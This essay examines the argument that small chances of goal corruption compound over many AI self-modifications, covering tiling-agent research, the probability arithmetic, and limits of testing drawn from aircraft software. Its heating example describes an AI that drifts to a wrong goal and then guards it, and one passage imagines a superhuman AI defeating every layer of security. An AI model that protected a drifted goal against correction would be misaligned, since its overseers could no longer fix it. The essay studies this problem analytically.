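# How small alignment errors add up when an AI modifies itself many times

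## The argument and where it came from

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial intelligence improves its own design or builds a better system to replace itself, and the improved version does the same. The statistician I. J. Good called the extreme case an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine as good as people at AI research would make itself better at that research, and the process would continue until machines far surpassed every human. What such machines would do depends on their goals, and therefore on whether the first machine's goals are passed on unchanged to the last.

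A self-modification step, or step for short, is one change in which an AI alters itself or replaces itself with a successor it has built. A step achieves goal preservation if the successor pursues the same goals as the system that built it. The per-step failure probability, p, is the chance that a single step fails to do this. In 2013 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that any fixed, independent chance of failure per step makes failure nearly certain over a billion steps, so each step must be almost perfectly reliable.

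A rewrite can change an AI's goal even when the text of the goal stays the same. Suppose an AI runs the heating of a large building, and its code contains the instruction to keep the temperature at 20, meaning degrees Celsius. The AI rewrites itself to run faster, and the new version reads the thermometers through better software that reports in Fahrenheit. The instruction still says 20, so the new version, though faster and steadier than the old one, holds the building at 20 degrees Fahrenheit, or about minus 7 Celsius. It also has no reason to correct this. When it considers a further rewrite, it checks whether the next version will hold the building at 20 degrees Fahrenheit, so any effort it makes to preserve its goal now protects the wrong goal.

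An AI generally has reason to keep its goal, because a successor with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, called the Singularity Institute until 2013), made this point in an essay of about 2006. He wrote that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. He might still swallow it if it were mislabeled, and the argument here concerns the similar case of an AI that changes its goal by mistake.

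### From "a large number" of steps to a billion

The same essay considers an AI that makes a mistake while trying to modify itself, and Yudkowsky compares the problem to chip design. Engineers cannot patch 155 million transistors after manufacture, so they verify the design beforehand with machine-checked proofs, and a formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI that checked its own changes this way might keep its goals stable through "a large number of self-modifications", but he does not say how many.

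The figure of a billion self-modifications appeared two years later in *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which described two ways rapid self-improvement could go. In what Yudkowsky called the default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its changes are improvements on balance but may introduce "value drift". Eventually it becomes clever enough to guarantee its own changes, and its values then freeze permanently. In the desired case, the AI never makes a change that might alter its values, and the techniques that guarantee this are strong enough for "a billion sequential self-modifications". The post is a list of positions that Yudkowsky expressly offered without justification, so it gives no reasoning for the number.

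Yudkowsky gave the reasoning on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI, in a discussion of a post on whether the Singularity Institute's plan was feasible. Some participants favoured what they called heuristic safety, which combines several partial precautions, none of them guaranteed to work. Yudkowsky answered that a design must avoid any conditionally independent chance of "goal system warping" at each step, because over "a billion modifications any conditionally independent probability will sum to ~1". (Strictly, the chance of at least one failure approaches 1, not the sum of the separate chances.) He claimed that a design which failed this requirement was doomed and that its builders would probably not notice, but he did not claim that meeting it would make a design safe. On his account, people who gave their approach a 40 per cent chance of working would face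 a chance of disaster close to 100 per cent, not the 60 per cent they expected.

Yudkowsky made his other statement of 2013 when he announced a draft paper, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle", on research by him and Marcello Herreshoff. LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents* dates the announcement to 6 June. In it, he explained why proof might matter to a self-modifying AI. The aim, he wrote, was for the total probability of catastrophe to contain no significant part that each self-modification adds independently, not "some chimera of absolute safety-feeling". He had earlier warned other people's projects about this risk, and he now made avoiding it a specification for his own. In the comments he restated the aim as "a billion successive self-modifications with no significant statistically independent chance of critical failure".

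Two months later, Muehlhauser (2013), in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, interviewed Fallenstein, a Bristol University researcher who had taken part in two of MIRI's workshops. Fallenstein made the same argument, that an AI has a reasonable chance of following the same goals "after billions of rewrites" only if the chance of going wrong is very low at every step. Fallenstein conceded that this was "not very quantitative".

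In these statements the number is always a billion or billions, and it seems to mean little more than "very many". The 2008 post contains figures that allow a rough check. Yudkowsky reckoned there that his argument would hold even if the rapid phase took two years, which he put at about 10^17 serial operations for processors running at 2 gigahertz. A billion steps in two years is about sixteen a second, which leaves each step about 10^8 serial operations. Many processors could work in parallel during that time, but no person could review the change. A figure of a billion therefore fits small changes that a machine makes and checks automatically, but not a succession of whole new systems that each take months to build.

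### The four premises

Neither Yudkowsky nor Fallenstein set the argument out formally. On a fair reading it runs as follows:

Premise 1: A self-improving AI takes a very large number of steps.

Premise 2: The per-step failure probability does not fall towards zero as the steps go on.

Premise 3: Failures are conditionally independent, meaning that each step adds a fresh chance of failure even given that all earlier steps went well.

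Premise 4: Failure is irreversible, meaning that no later step restores the original goals.

Conclusion: Unless the per-step failure probability is minute, the AI will almost certainly lose its original goals somewhere along the way.

The conclusion follows from the four premises by elementary probability, because the chance of getting through N steps unharmed is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. But one can reject any of the premises while accepting the other three, and participants in the 2013 discussions disputed each of them.

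One commenter asked why the tiling paper modelled self-modification as a long line of closely similar successors. A person who wanted longer arms could graft on slivers of tissue one at a time, or could grow a finished pair in a laboratory and swap them in, and the commenter thought an AI would more probably do something like the latter. Yudkowsky replied that some modifications would be large and others small, that the small ones might bring many of the gains, and that a good method of checking should not make them much harder to make. His reply is a reason to allow for a great many steps, but not evidence that an AI would take them. It is also unclear what counts as a step. A graduate student in the same discussion observed that nearly any form of learning is self-modification, so existing AI programs modify themselves all the time. If every such adjustment is a step, N could easily reach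 a billion, but most steps would not affect the goals and p for a typical step may be tiny. If only a redesign of the whole system counts, p may be considerable and N small. The argument needs to use the same definition of a step for both p and N.

The argument also fails if the chance of disaster falls fast enough from step to step. If it is 1 per cent at the first step, 0.1 per cent at the next and 0.01 per cent at the one after, and keeps falling at that rate, the total comes to little more than 1 per cent however many steps follow. Another commenter made a similar point. The natural reason to expect a fall is that a more capable AI should be better at checking its successors. A sceptic in the thread replied that the chances would hardly drop that fast unless people or lesser AIs solved many problems for the system from outside, and doubted that they would have time. Yudkowsky's own default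 case from 2008 already includes a fall of this kind, because the AI reaches a point at which it can guarantee its changes, and its values stay fixed from then on. Almost all the danger in that case lies in the early, haphazard steps, and the outcome could be bad even with far fewer than a billion of them.

The 2008 account also describes a different kind of failure from the later ones. It describes drift, in which a system's goals move gradually away from the starting point, whereas the 2013 argument treats every step as either a success or a failure. The four premises don't allow for a small deviation that a later one happens to cancel.

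The most technical premise is that the risks at each step are independent, and proof was supposed to make that premise false. Suppose an AI checks every step by proof from the same set of axioms, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the axioms are wrong in a way that ruins the result. Each step then carries a 1 per cent risk, but the risk comes from the same axioms every time. The whole chain holds if the axioms are sound and fails if they are not, so a billion steps are about as safe as one.

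Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, thought that there were ways other than logic to get this effect. He would first try a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present one, so that any possible move towards failure is balanced by a possible move away from it. When Muehlhauser put this suggestion to Fallenstein, Fallenstein had already worked the idea through on LessWrong. In Fallenstein's version, the AI has a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 means permanent catastrophe, and at every step the expected next score is at least as high as the present one. The chance that the score is still above 0 at any later time is then at least as high as the starting score. An AI that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99 per cent chance of never failing, over any number of steps, even though each step involves chance.

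The result is correct, but Fallenstein thought it mostly restated the problem, because it gives no method for making a real system meet the condition. A 99 per cent chance of surviving forever also requires the new risks at all later steps to total about 1 per cent, so the risk per step must still shrink. Steinhardt argued that the restatement was useful in itself. It suggests a rule under which an AI may take a risk only if it expects to gain information that reduces later risks by as much. In the interview, Fallenstein granted that the approach permits slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but still held that most steps would need extremely high confidence.

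The remaining premise is irreversibility. The heating example gives a reason to believe it, since a system that has lost its goal will protect the replacement. *What I Think, If Not Why* says that careful researchers understand "that a single misstep could be fatal". In the later thread on the institute's plan, Yudkowsky accepted alarms that stop an AI when something looks wrong, but only as grounds for abandoning the whole design. He considered it suicidal to correct the fault and declare the AI back on track. The obvious objection, that engineers find and fix bugs, denies this premise. Other participants granted that repair would be hopeless once an AI was improving itself at a runaway pace, but disputed that the first capable AIs would do so. If improvement were slower, there would be fewer steps in a given time and more opportunity for someone outside the system to intervene.

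### What tiling agents research set out to do

A tiling agent is an agent whose decision rule approves building successors that use the same rule, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published a walkthrough of the paper in December 2013 that framed its question as how a parent agent can trust the descendants it builds. If the child reasons from the same axioms by the same methods, the parent ought to trust the child at least as much as it trusts itself. The parent must also be able to do this without predicting everything the child will do, because a child it could fully predict would be no cleverer than the parent and there would be little point in building it.

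Fallenstein explained the plan to Muehlhauser with a toy model in which an AI takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to a good outcome. Such an AI will not give itself bad goals, because it will find no proof that doing so turns out well. It should also be able to approve a successor with the same goals, because the successor too will act only on proof of a good outcome. This last step fails because of the Löbian obstacle in the paper's title. The AI has to infer "this is good" from "my successor has proved that this is good", and a theorem of the logician Martin Löb rules out this inference for any sufficiently strong formal system that reasons about its own proofs.

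The billion-step argument is the reason to go to such trouble for proofs. A test leaves some chance of error, and the next change needs another test. A proof is as strong as its axioms, and if they are true, it adds no significant risk at each step. Yudkowsky thought it realistic to demand proofs because the early self-modifications would take place inside a computer chip, which is a highly deterministic environment. Fallenstein acknowledged that a cosmic ray can always upset a transistor. The remedy would be to prove the property for an ideal computer, then use error-correcting techniques and probabilistic reasoning to make it extremely likely to hold on a real one.

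People often revise themselves without proving theorems about it, and Muehlhauser raised the case of someone who feels able to do this many times and keep the same goals. Fallenstein answered that human changes are slight. People become environmentalists or stop being environmentalists, but nobody comes to believe that all everyday tools must be triangular, and changes to a mind's basic architecture could produce changes that extreme. Muehlhauser added that his own move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism had, as far as anyone knows, left his brain's core learning algorithm unchanged. These replies make the human case a weaker reason for confidence that an AI would keep its goals, but they include no estimate of how often an AI would fail to do so.

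Yudkowsky wrote in the announcement that the paper's content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". In the comments he said that the logical difficulty would not block the development of AI and that the formalism would not suit an actual system. He compared the work to a description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from a program that can beat a grandmaster, but someone who could not give the description would be confused about the game. The graduate student who had raised the point about learning doubted that an AI would need to prove its modifications safe, or that it could.

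Research on the problem has continued, but it no longer relies on the argument's original form. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) defines the problem in terms of properties. A set of properties tiles if its presence in both predecessor and successor guarantees that no self-modification will change it. The reason for studying the problem no longer depends on the number of steps. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski gives the reason as either the possibility that powerful AI systems may gain access to their own source code or neural weights and modify themselves, or caution in case attempts to rule this out have failed. He also notes that a desirable property is unlikely to tile on its own, because the argument that it will persist depends on other features of the agent, which must persist too.

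## What reliability per step the arithmetic requires

Suppose the AI has the same probability p of failing at every step, however well the earlier steps went. It then gets through one step with probability 1 − p, two steps with probability (1 − p)^2, and N steps with probability (1 − p)^N. For small p this is very close to e^(−Np), because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is −p plus terms in p^2 and higher powers, which are too small to matter here.

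The total risk therefore depends only on the product Np. If Np is 0.01, the AI has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its goals throughout. If Np is 1, the chance is 37 per cent, and if Np is 4.6, it is 1 per cent. To hold the total risk to 1 per cent, p must be about 0.01 divided by N.

| Steps (N) | p that gives a total risk of 1% | p that gives a total risk of 50% | Total risk if p is one in a million |
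|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^-3 | 0.067 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 10^-5 | 6.9 × 10^-4 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 10^-8 | 6.9 × 10^-7 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 10^-11 | 6.9 × 10^-10 | practically 100% |

The 1 per cent target is arbitrary, but a looser one makes little difference. Accepting even odds of disaster allows a p about 70 times larger, which for a billion steps is still less than one in a billion. The total risk also goes from low to nearly certain over a narrow range of p. Over a billion steps, a p of 10^-11 gives a total risk of 1 per cent, and a p of 4.6 × 10^-9 gives 99 per cent. Designers whose estimate of p could be wrong by several powers of ten cannot tell whether disaster is unlikely or almost certain.

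This affects how to read Yudkowsky's remark that people who gave their approach a 40 per cent chance of working faced almost certain disaster. If p is a known constant, a 40 per cent chance of surviving a billion steps means that p is about 9 × 10^-10, and nobody who combines a few partial precautions has grounds for such an exact figure. But if the 40 per cent expresses the designers' confidence that p is far below one in a billion, it remains about 40 per cent after a billion steps. Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster then rests on his judgement, which the formula cannot support, that no such design has a p that small. He wrote that he had seen many ideas that seemed to their inventors to have a 40 per cent chance and in fact had none.

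### The figures 10^-100 and 10^-10

The smallest per-step probability in the LessWrong discussions is 10^-100. Over a billion steps, the total risk would be 10^-91, which is 10^89 times stricter than a 1 per cent target. Yudkowsky used the figure but took it from a commenter, evidently Steinhardt. In announcing the tiling paper, Yudkowsky had called statistical testing unsuitable for changes that could cause catastrophic failure. The commenter objected that some statistical methods do yield statements such as "probability of a failure existing is at most 10^(-100)". Yudkowsky replied that if someone could give him that probability per self-modification, using techniques whose assumptions were true, "I'll take it and not be picky about the source". He was accepting the figure he was offered, and his doubts were about the assumptions. The commenter later said he could easily have changed the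 100 to 400.

A much larger N would justify a much smaller p, and another participant half-jokingly estimated how large N could get. The universe contains about 10^80 atoms and a human being about 10^28, so 1 per cent of the universe contains enough matter for 10^50 human-sized thinkers. If every 10^10 thinkers produce one invention as important as artificial general intelligence, 10^50 thinkers would produce 10^40 such inventions. With a risk of 10^-100 for each, the total risk would be 10^-60. To reach even a 1 per cent limit on total risk at that rate, an AI would need 10^98 steps, or 10^18 for every atom in the universe.

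A requirement of 10^-100 would also rule out the method that Yudkowsky favoured, because, as the same participant pointed out, a deterministic theorem prover running on existing hardware goes wrong with a probability far above that. Yudkowsky described how to reach such numbers by starting from transistors that rarely fail and proving that the whole program still works if any one instruction goes awry. Let m be the expected number of faults during a step. If faults are independent and the program tolerates one of them, a step fails only when two or more occur, and for small m the chance of that is about m^2/2. Reducing this chance to 10^-11, as a billion steps would require, takes an m of about 4.5 × 10^-6, while reducing it to 10^-100 takes an m of about 10^-50. The requirement for a billion steps is severe, but engineers can at least discuss it, and the figure of 10^-100 makes the problem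 look far worse than it is.

Another commenter made the opposite error and treated a small probability as fatal too soon. He imagined an AI that accepted a 10^-10 chance of value drift at every step because it did not want to waste computing power on safety, and he concluded that everyone would die. Over a billion steps, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent, which few people would accept but which is far from certain death. The probability of failure reaches 50 per cent after 6.9 billion steps and 99 per cent after 46 billion, or about 14 and 92 years at a billion steps every two years. His conclusion is correct if the AI modifies itself indefinitely and never becomes more careful. It would then be correct for any fixed p above zero, even 10^-100.

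### How the definition of a step moves N

Suppose an AI makes a billion small changes to itself and issues a new version after every hundred million. To keep the total risk near 1%, p must be 10^-11 if each change counts as a step (N = 10^9), or 10^-3 if each version does (N = 10). These requirements are the same, because a version containing a hundred million changes, each with a risk of 10^-11, has a risk of about 10^-3. Grouping changes into versions divides N and multiplies p by the same factor, so Np stays the same. A risk of one in a thousand may be a sensible guess for a whole new version, but using it for each small change and multiplying by a billion would wrongly predict a catastrophe.

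The equivalence holds if the risk of a version equals the combined risk of its changes. But a test of the finished version might reveal a fault that the checks on single changes missed, or a hundred changes that are harmless individually might do harm together. In either case, the risk per version is the figure to use, because adding up the risks of the small changes won't give the same result.

Counted this way, a developer that replaced its model ten times a year for ten years would take a hundred steps, which is closer to present practice than a billion. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, it would need p, the chance of failure per step, to be 10^-4. If p were 1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure would be 63 per cent. The argument is much weaker at a hundred steps than at a billion, but it still applies, because a p that would seem respectable for a single release makes failure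 likely over the decade.

Leaving steps out of the count can make the requirement easier to meet, unlike bundling them. Yudkowsky's warning about testing applied to changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to code that affects how the AI represents or interprets its goals. If only one change in a thousand is of that kind, a billion changes include a million dangerous ones, and each can be allowed a risk of 10^-8 instead of 10^-11. This works only if the other 999 million changes are almost perfectly harmless, because at 10^-11 each they would use up almost all of the 1 per cent total risk allowed.

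It is hard to say which changes are harmless. One commenter suggested an AI with a fixed thinking algorithm, a fixed decision algorithm that contains its highest goal, and a database of beliefs that changes as the AI learns. Such an AI never rewrites its own code, so by one definition N is zero. But the commenter pointed out that the goal only makes sense given certain beliefs, and those beliefs can change. The heating system that switched to Fahrenheit went wrong in this way.

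Others tried to formally distinguish learning from self-modification. One participant argued that a calculator does not modify itself in any sense that matters, because it changes the contents of its memory but never its rules. Another replied that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer whose own rules never change, can simulate a machine that modifies its own rules. Nobody in the exchange found a definition that avoids this difficulty. N therefore has to include every change that could alter what the system pursues, wherever in the system it occurs, and a count of code revisions could be far too low.

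Participants in another online exchange avoided defining a step by stating the risk per year, which is p multiplied by the number of steps in a year. At half a billion steps a year, a p of 10^-11 gives a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent. A yearly figure is easier to compare with other dangers, but it hides the effect of speed. An AI that modifies itself ten times as fast has ten times the yearly risk, unless its steps become ten times as reliable.

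N is also partly a matter of choice. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of Steinhardt's own brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes, using careful but imperfect reasoning to decide which are safe. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would either end up with very different values or stop working, or else calculate how much confidence each change needed, find that it could not reach that level, and stop well short of a billion changes. In the terms of the table, an emulation that can get p no lower than 10^-5 can take a thousand steps at a total risk of 1 per cent. Steinhardt did not think that this example captured their disagreement. He had asked why an AI's reasoning about itself should differ so fundamentally from that of people, who predict their own behaviour somewhat reliably without proofs. That level of reliability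 is enough for ten steps and perhaps for a thousand, but a billion steps would require extraordinary reliability.

### When the risk falls from step to step

The calculation so far has used the same value of p for every step. The series that starts at 1 per cent and falls tenfold at each step does not make failure certain, because its terms add up to only about 1.1 per cent. More generally, let p_k be the risk at step k, given that all earlier steps went well. The total risk is at most the sum of the p_k, and the chance that the AI keeps its goals is at most e raised to minus that sum. If the sum is finite and no single step is certain to fail, the AI has a positive chance of keeping its goals forever. If the sum grows without limit, the AI will eventually lose them.

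Even if the risk falls from step to step, it may fall too slowly. Each row below starts with a risk of 1 per cent at the first step.

| Risk at step k | Risk at the 1,000th step | Total risk over a billion steps | Total risk over unlimited steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (no fall) | 10^-2 | practically 100% | 100% |
| 0.01/√k | 3.2 × 10^-4 | practically 100% | 100% |
| 0.01/k | 10^-5 | 19% | 100% |
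| 0.01/k^2 | 10^-8 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| tenfold fall at each step | 10^-1001 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

If the risk falls tenfold at each step, as the commenter proposed, it soon becomes infinitesimal, although he said it need not be. In his series it passes below 10^-11 at the eleventh step and reaches 10^-100, the extreme figure mentioned above, at the ninety-ninth. Any series of risks that adds up to 1 per cent over a billion steps must average 10^-11 per step, whatever order the risks come in. A falling risk allows an AI to be less reliable at the start, when it is least able to check its own work, but the great majority of later steps must still be at least about as safe as in the original argument. The objection is therefore sound as a matter of probability, and it means that the human designers can leave most of the work of achieving extreme reliability to the AI's later versions.

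Whether the later versions would do the work is a separate question. The sceptic who replied to the commenter asked how the risks could fall if they were statistically independent. They can fall because independent events can have different probabilities, as a coin toss and a die roll do. The sceptic also doubted that outside help would come in time, and that doubt is harder to dismiss. The commenter expected an AI's goals to become steadier by default, and compared this to China's economy, which stagnated for a long time and later grew very regularly. The analogy is weak because an economy can grow through almost any mixture of industries, whereas goal preservation requires one particular set of goals. An AI might well become steadily better at keeping its goals after it has already lost the original ones.

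A better reason to expect the risk per step to fall is that an AI with more computing power could use some of it to make its changes more secure. The participant who suggested this added that the strategy "would have to come from somewhere". An early version of the AI must already care enough about its goals, and understand the danger well enough, to do the extra checking, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it will. The risk per step may also have a floor. Another participant mentioned a flipped bit in memory that changes what the AI maximises. If such accidents have a constant probability per step, however small, the sum of the risks over endless steps is infinite. A floor of 10^-12 would add only 0.1 per cent over a billion steps, so it matters for an AI that never stops modifying itself but hardly at all for the case Yudkowsky described.

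### When one hidden flaw causes all the failures

One participant in the debate over the institute's plan also objected to treating the steps as independent, arguing that if an AI's method of modifying itself is flawed, the resulting failures share a cause. Either the design contains the flaw, which then causes steps to fail at some rate, or it does not. A few failed steps would make it certain that the design was flawed, and ten steps without a failure would make a flaw less likely.

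Suppose, for example, that a design has a fixed but unknown p, and that an observer initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The AI then takes 10 clean steps. By Bayes' rule, the observer now weights each value of p by (1 − p)^10, the chance that it would produce ten clean steps, and the average value of p under this weighting is 1/12. The chance that the next 1,000 steps are also clean is the average of (1 − p)^1000 under the same weighting, which is 11/1011, or about 1.1 per cent. If the observer had instead assumed that p was exactly 1/12, the chance would have been (11/12)^1000, or about 10^-38.

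The two answers differ so much because the observer's 1.1 per cent comes almost entirely from the possibility that p is very small, about one in a thousand or less, which ten clean steps do not rule out. Using the average value of p in the survival formula ignores this possibility and greatly exaggerates the danger. Anyone who estimates a typical risk per step and compounds it over a billion steps makes the same error, unless the estimate is very precise.

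Still, a 1.1 per cent chance of survival is low, and over a billion further steps it falls to about 11 in a billion. A shared cause does not make survival likely over many steps if every candidate value of p is above zero and the observer has no special reason to favour the tiny ones. The result changes if the observer thinks there may be no flaw. Suppose the observer gives half the initial probability to "no flaw", with p equal to zero, and spreads the other half evenly over all values as before. A flawless design is certain to produce ten clean steps, and a flawed one does so with an average probability of 1/11, so ten clean steps raise the probability of no flaw from 1/2 to 11/12. The chance of another 1,000 clean steps is then about 92 per cent, and the chance of another billion is almost the same.

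The condition on falling risks also applies to these figures. With the even spread alone, the chance that the next step fails after n clean ones is 1/(n + 2), and the sum of these chances grows without limit. With half the probability on "no flaw", the chance is 1/(n + 2)^2, and the sum is finite. Here, though, the chance falls because the observer is learning which kind of design the AI is. The AI itself is not becoming more reliable, since its p stays fixed.

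The 92 per cent depends heavily on what the observer believed beforehand. If the initial probability of "no flaw" is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 2, ten clean steps raise it only to 10 per cent, and that is roughly the chance of surviving a billion more. The even spread is also a generous assumption, because it makes most flaws large enough to show up quickly. If instead the only possible flaw spoils one step in a million, the probability of "no flaw" stays at about a half after ten clean steps, and the flaw, if present, will almost certainly ruin the AI within a billion steps. The participant who raised the objection conceded that early successes are little evidence about flaws that rarely show.

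Proof is the obvious justification for putting a large share of the probability on exactly zero, and it is the one Yudkowsky had in mind, but a proof can be wrong. A cryptography research assistant who joined the debate said that students ask for the probability that an attacker will break a system. A theorem may give a very small number, but the next question is how likely its proof is to be correct. The assistant knew of a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false after a student tried to implement it. Such an error may be far more probable than the tiny figure in the theorem, but the AI runs this risk once, as with a false axiom, rather than at every step.

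A shared flaw can also increase the risk by defeating several checks on the same step. Suppose one proposed change in ten would damage the goals, and five checks each miss one bad change in a hundred. If the checks miss changes independently, a bad change gets past all five with probability 10^-10, and p is 10^-11, which is what a billion steps require. If all five miss the same changes, they catch no more than one check would, and p is 10^-3. The participants disagreed about which case was more realistic. One argued that every additional layer of security must reduce the risk somewhat, while another expected a superhuman AI to find a single weakness that humans could not imagine and that defeated every layer.

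*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a related limit in present systems, where a frozen base model produces the agent's behaviour and tests called gates determine which behaviour to keep. If the model's errors are random, some of its attempts will be good and a gate can select them. But if the errors are systematic and the reward arrives only at the end of a task, there are no good attempts to select.

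## Whether testing can establish so low a failure rate

Yudkowsky called statistical testing unsuitable for dangerous self-modifications and gave the example of an evolutionary algorithm, which tries candidate programs on a set of test problems and keeps those with the best average score. A program can have an excellent average and still contain a rare, catastrophic error. One commenter replied that such algorithms seldom change the measure of success, except in models where every part of the system can change. A self-rewriting AI can also change every part of itself, so it falls under this exception.

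Yudkowsky asked how the statistical methods Steinhardt had in mind could guarantee a failure rate of 10^-100 for a general problem without 10^100 trials, since fewer trials cannot rule out a failure that occurs once in 10^100 uses. Even 10^100 trials would support that rate only if the test conditions matched those the system would later meet "down to the 100th decimal place". If one real situation in 10^50 is fatal and the tests leave it out, the true failure rate is 10^-50, however many tests the system passes.

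Yudkowsky allowed an exception for tests that can be repeated in independent trials. If each trial has a 50 per cent chance of detecting that a system lacks some desired property, the chance that such a system passes 333 trials is below 10^-100. In a common test for large prime numbers, for example, a number that is not prime has at least a three in four chance of failing each round.

Steinhardt answered that it depends on the kind of guarantee one wants. He said he could show with that level of confidence that two quantities differ on average by at most 0.01, using far fewer than 10^100 samples, provided the samples were close to independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, supports this, since it implies that about 1.2 million independent trials are enough to estimate a success rate to within 0.01 with less than a 10^-100 chance of error. He added that if a problem has no structure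 at all, nobody can prove anything about it either. He thought it unimaginative to assume that a problem could have enough structure for strong proofs about self-modification but none that statistics could exploit.

Steinhardt and Yudkowsky used 10^-100 for different things. In Steinhardt's example it is the chance that the test has led to a wrong conclusion, and the conclusion itself can be quite loose. Yudkowsky wanted it to be the rate at which the system fails. Someone can be almost perfectly certain that a system fails in at most 1 per cent of cases, but it may still fail in 1 per cent, which makes failure certain over a billion steps. The example therefore does not meet Yudkowsky's demand, but the point about structure stands, and Yudkowsky concedes it in his own exception. Tests are very good at catching faults that appear often. A trial run would reveal the heating system's switch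 to Fahrenheit within hours. It probably would not reveal a fault that changes the goal only when two thermometers break on the same night, and neither man gave a reason to think that errors in an AI's goals would mostly be easy to notice.

### How many clean trials it takes

The survival formula applies to trials as well as steps, so a system's chance of getting through n trials without a failure drops to 5 per cent when np is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that p is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500.

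To keep the total risk over N steps to 1 per cent, p must be 0.01/N, so by the rule, testers need 300 clean trials for every step the AI will take.

| Planned steps | Required p | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^-4 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 million | 10^-8 | 3 × 10^8 | 9.5 years |
| 1 billion | 10^-11 | 3 × 10^11 | 9,500 years |

These times are optimistic, because each trial has to be a self-modification step like the ones the AI will make later, and someone has to find out whether the AI's goals survived it. If each step means building a whole new model, a developer that built ten models a year would need 3,000 years to run even 30,000 trials.

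Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra trials than establishing a lower failure rate. Reducing the tester's doubt from 5 per cent to 10^-100 requires np to be about 230 instead of 3, or 77 times as many trials. Showing that p is at most 10^-100, with only 95 per cent confidence, takes 3 × 10^100 trials.

The rule also assumes that p is the same in every trial, but there is no reason to expect this of a system that modifies itself. Applying results from the first version to the thousandth requires assuming that later steps are no more dangerous than the tested ones. Past trials cannot show whether this is true. Later steps may be safer, if later versions check their work better, or more dangerous, if later versions alter parts of the design that earlier ones left alone.

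Another difficulty, described in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, is that most guarantees in learning theory assume the data and the evaluator are fixed independently of the learner, whereas a self-evolving agent produces both. The guarantees may still hold for such an agent, but the theorems no longer give a reason to rely on them. The paper leaves it as an open conjecture whether the guarantees it borrows still hold.

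### What engineers found with aircraft software

Software engineers had met the same problem twenty years before the LessWrong exchange, and two 1993 papers worked it out in detail. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) listed the targets then in force. Civil airliners had to have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour, and a safety-critical processor for urban trains had to fail with a probability below 10^-12 per hour. The aircraft target is not excessive, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

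*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the other paper, came from NASA. In it, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a 10^-9 probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. Ten copies would shorten the wait to 114,000 years and 10,000 copies to 114 years, but such systems cost so much that testers could rarely use more than ten. These figures assume that the probability of failure stays constant. If it changed over time, Butler and Finelli noted, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing.

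Repairing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. In one experiment that the NASA paper analysed, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the twenty-third would take 340,000 years of testing. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

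A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no upper limit on the damage that fault could do. In their view, the only way to become confident in a repair seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. They also considered improving a product through a series of small changes, with each version kept in service long enough to build up a convincing record. For ordinary machinery, this can in principle raise reliability from modest to very high. With some large programs, however, reliability levels off because further fixes eventually become as likely to do harm as good. A self-modifying AI is in a worse position than these programs if it makes its next change before the last one has built up any record.

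Running several separately written programs and letting them vote doesn't help much either. If each of three versions fails independently on one input in a million, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing can expose joint failures when they are frequent, but it cannot show that they are rare enough. Butler and Finelli gave the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

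Littlewood and Strigini also considered an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for a time t without failing. This observer should give it an even chance of running for another t. By the same formula, an AI would have to make about 99 billion modifications to itself without failing before the observer could give it a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion more. Someone who already has good reason to expect high reliability needs less evidence, but then most of their confidence comes from that reason and little from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who tests a system for just a thousand hours can conclude that its median time to failure is a million hours only if they more or less believed it at the start.

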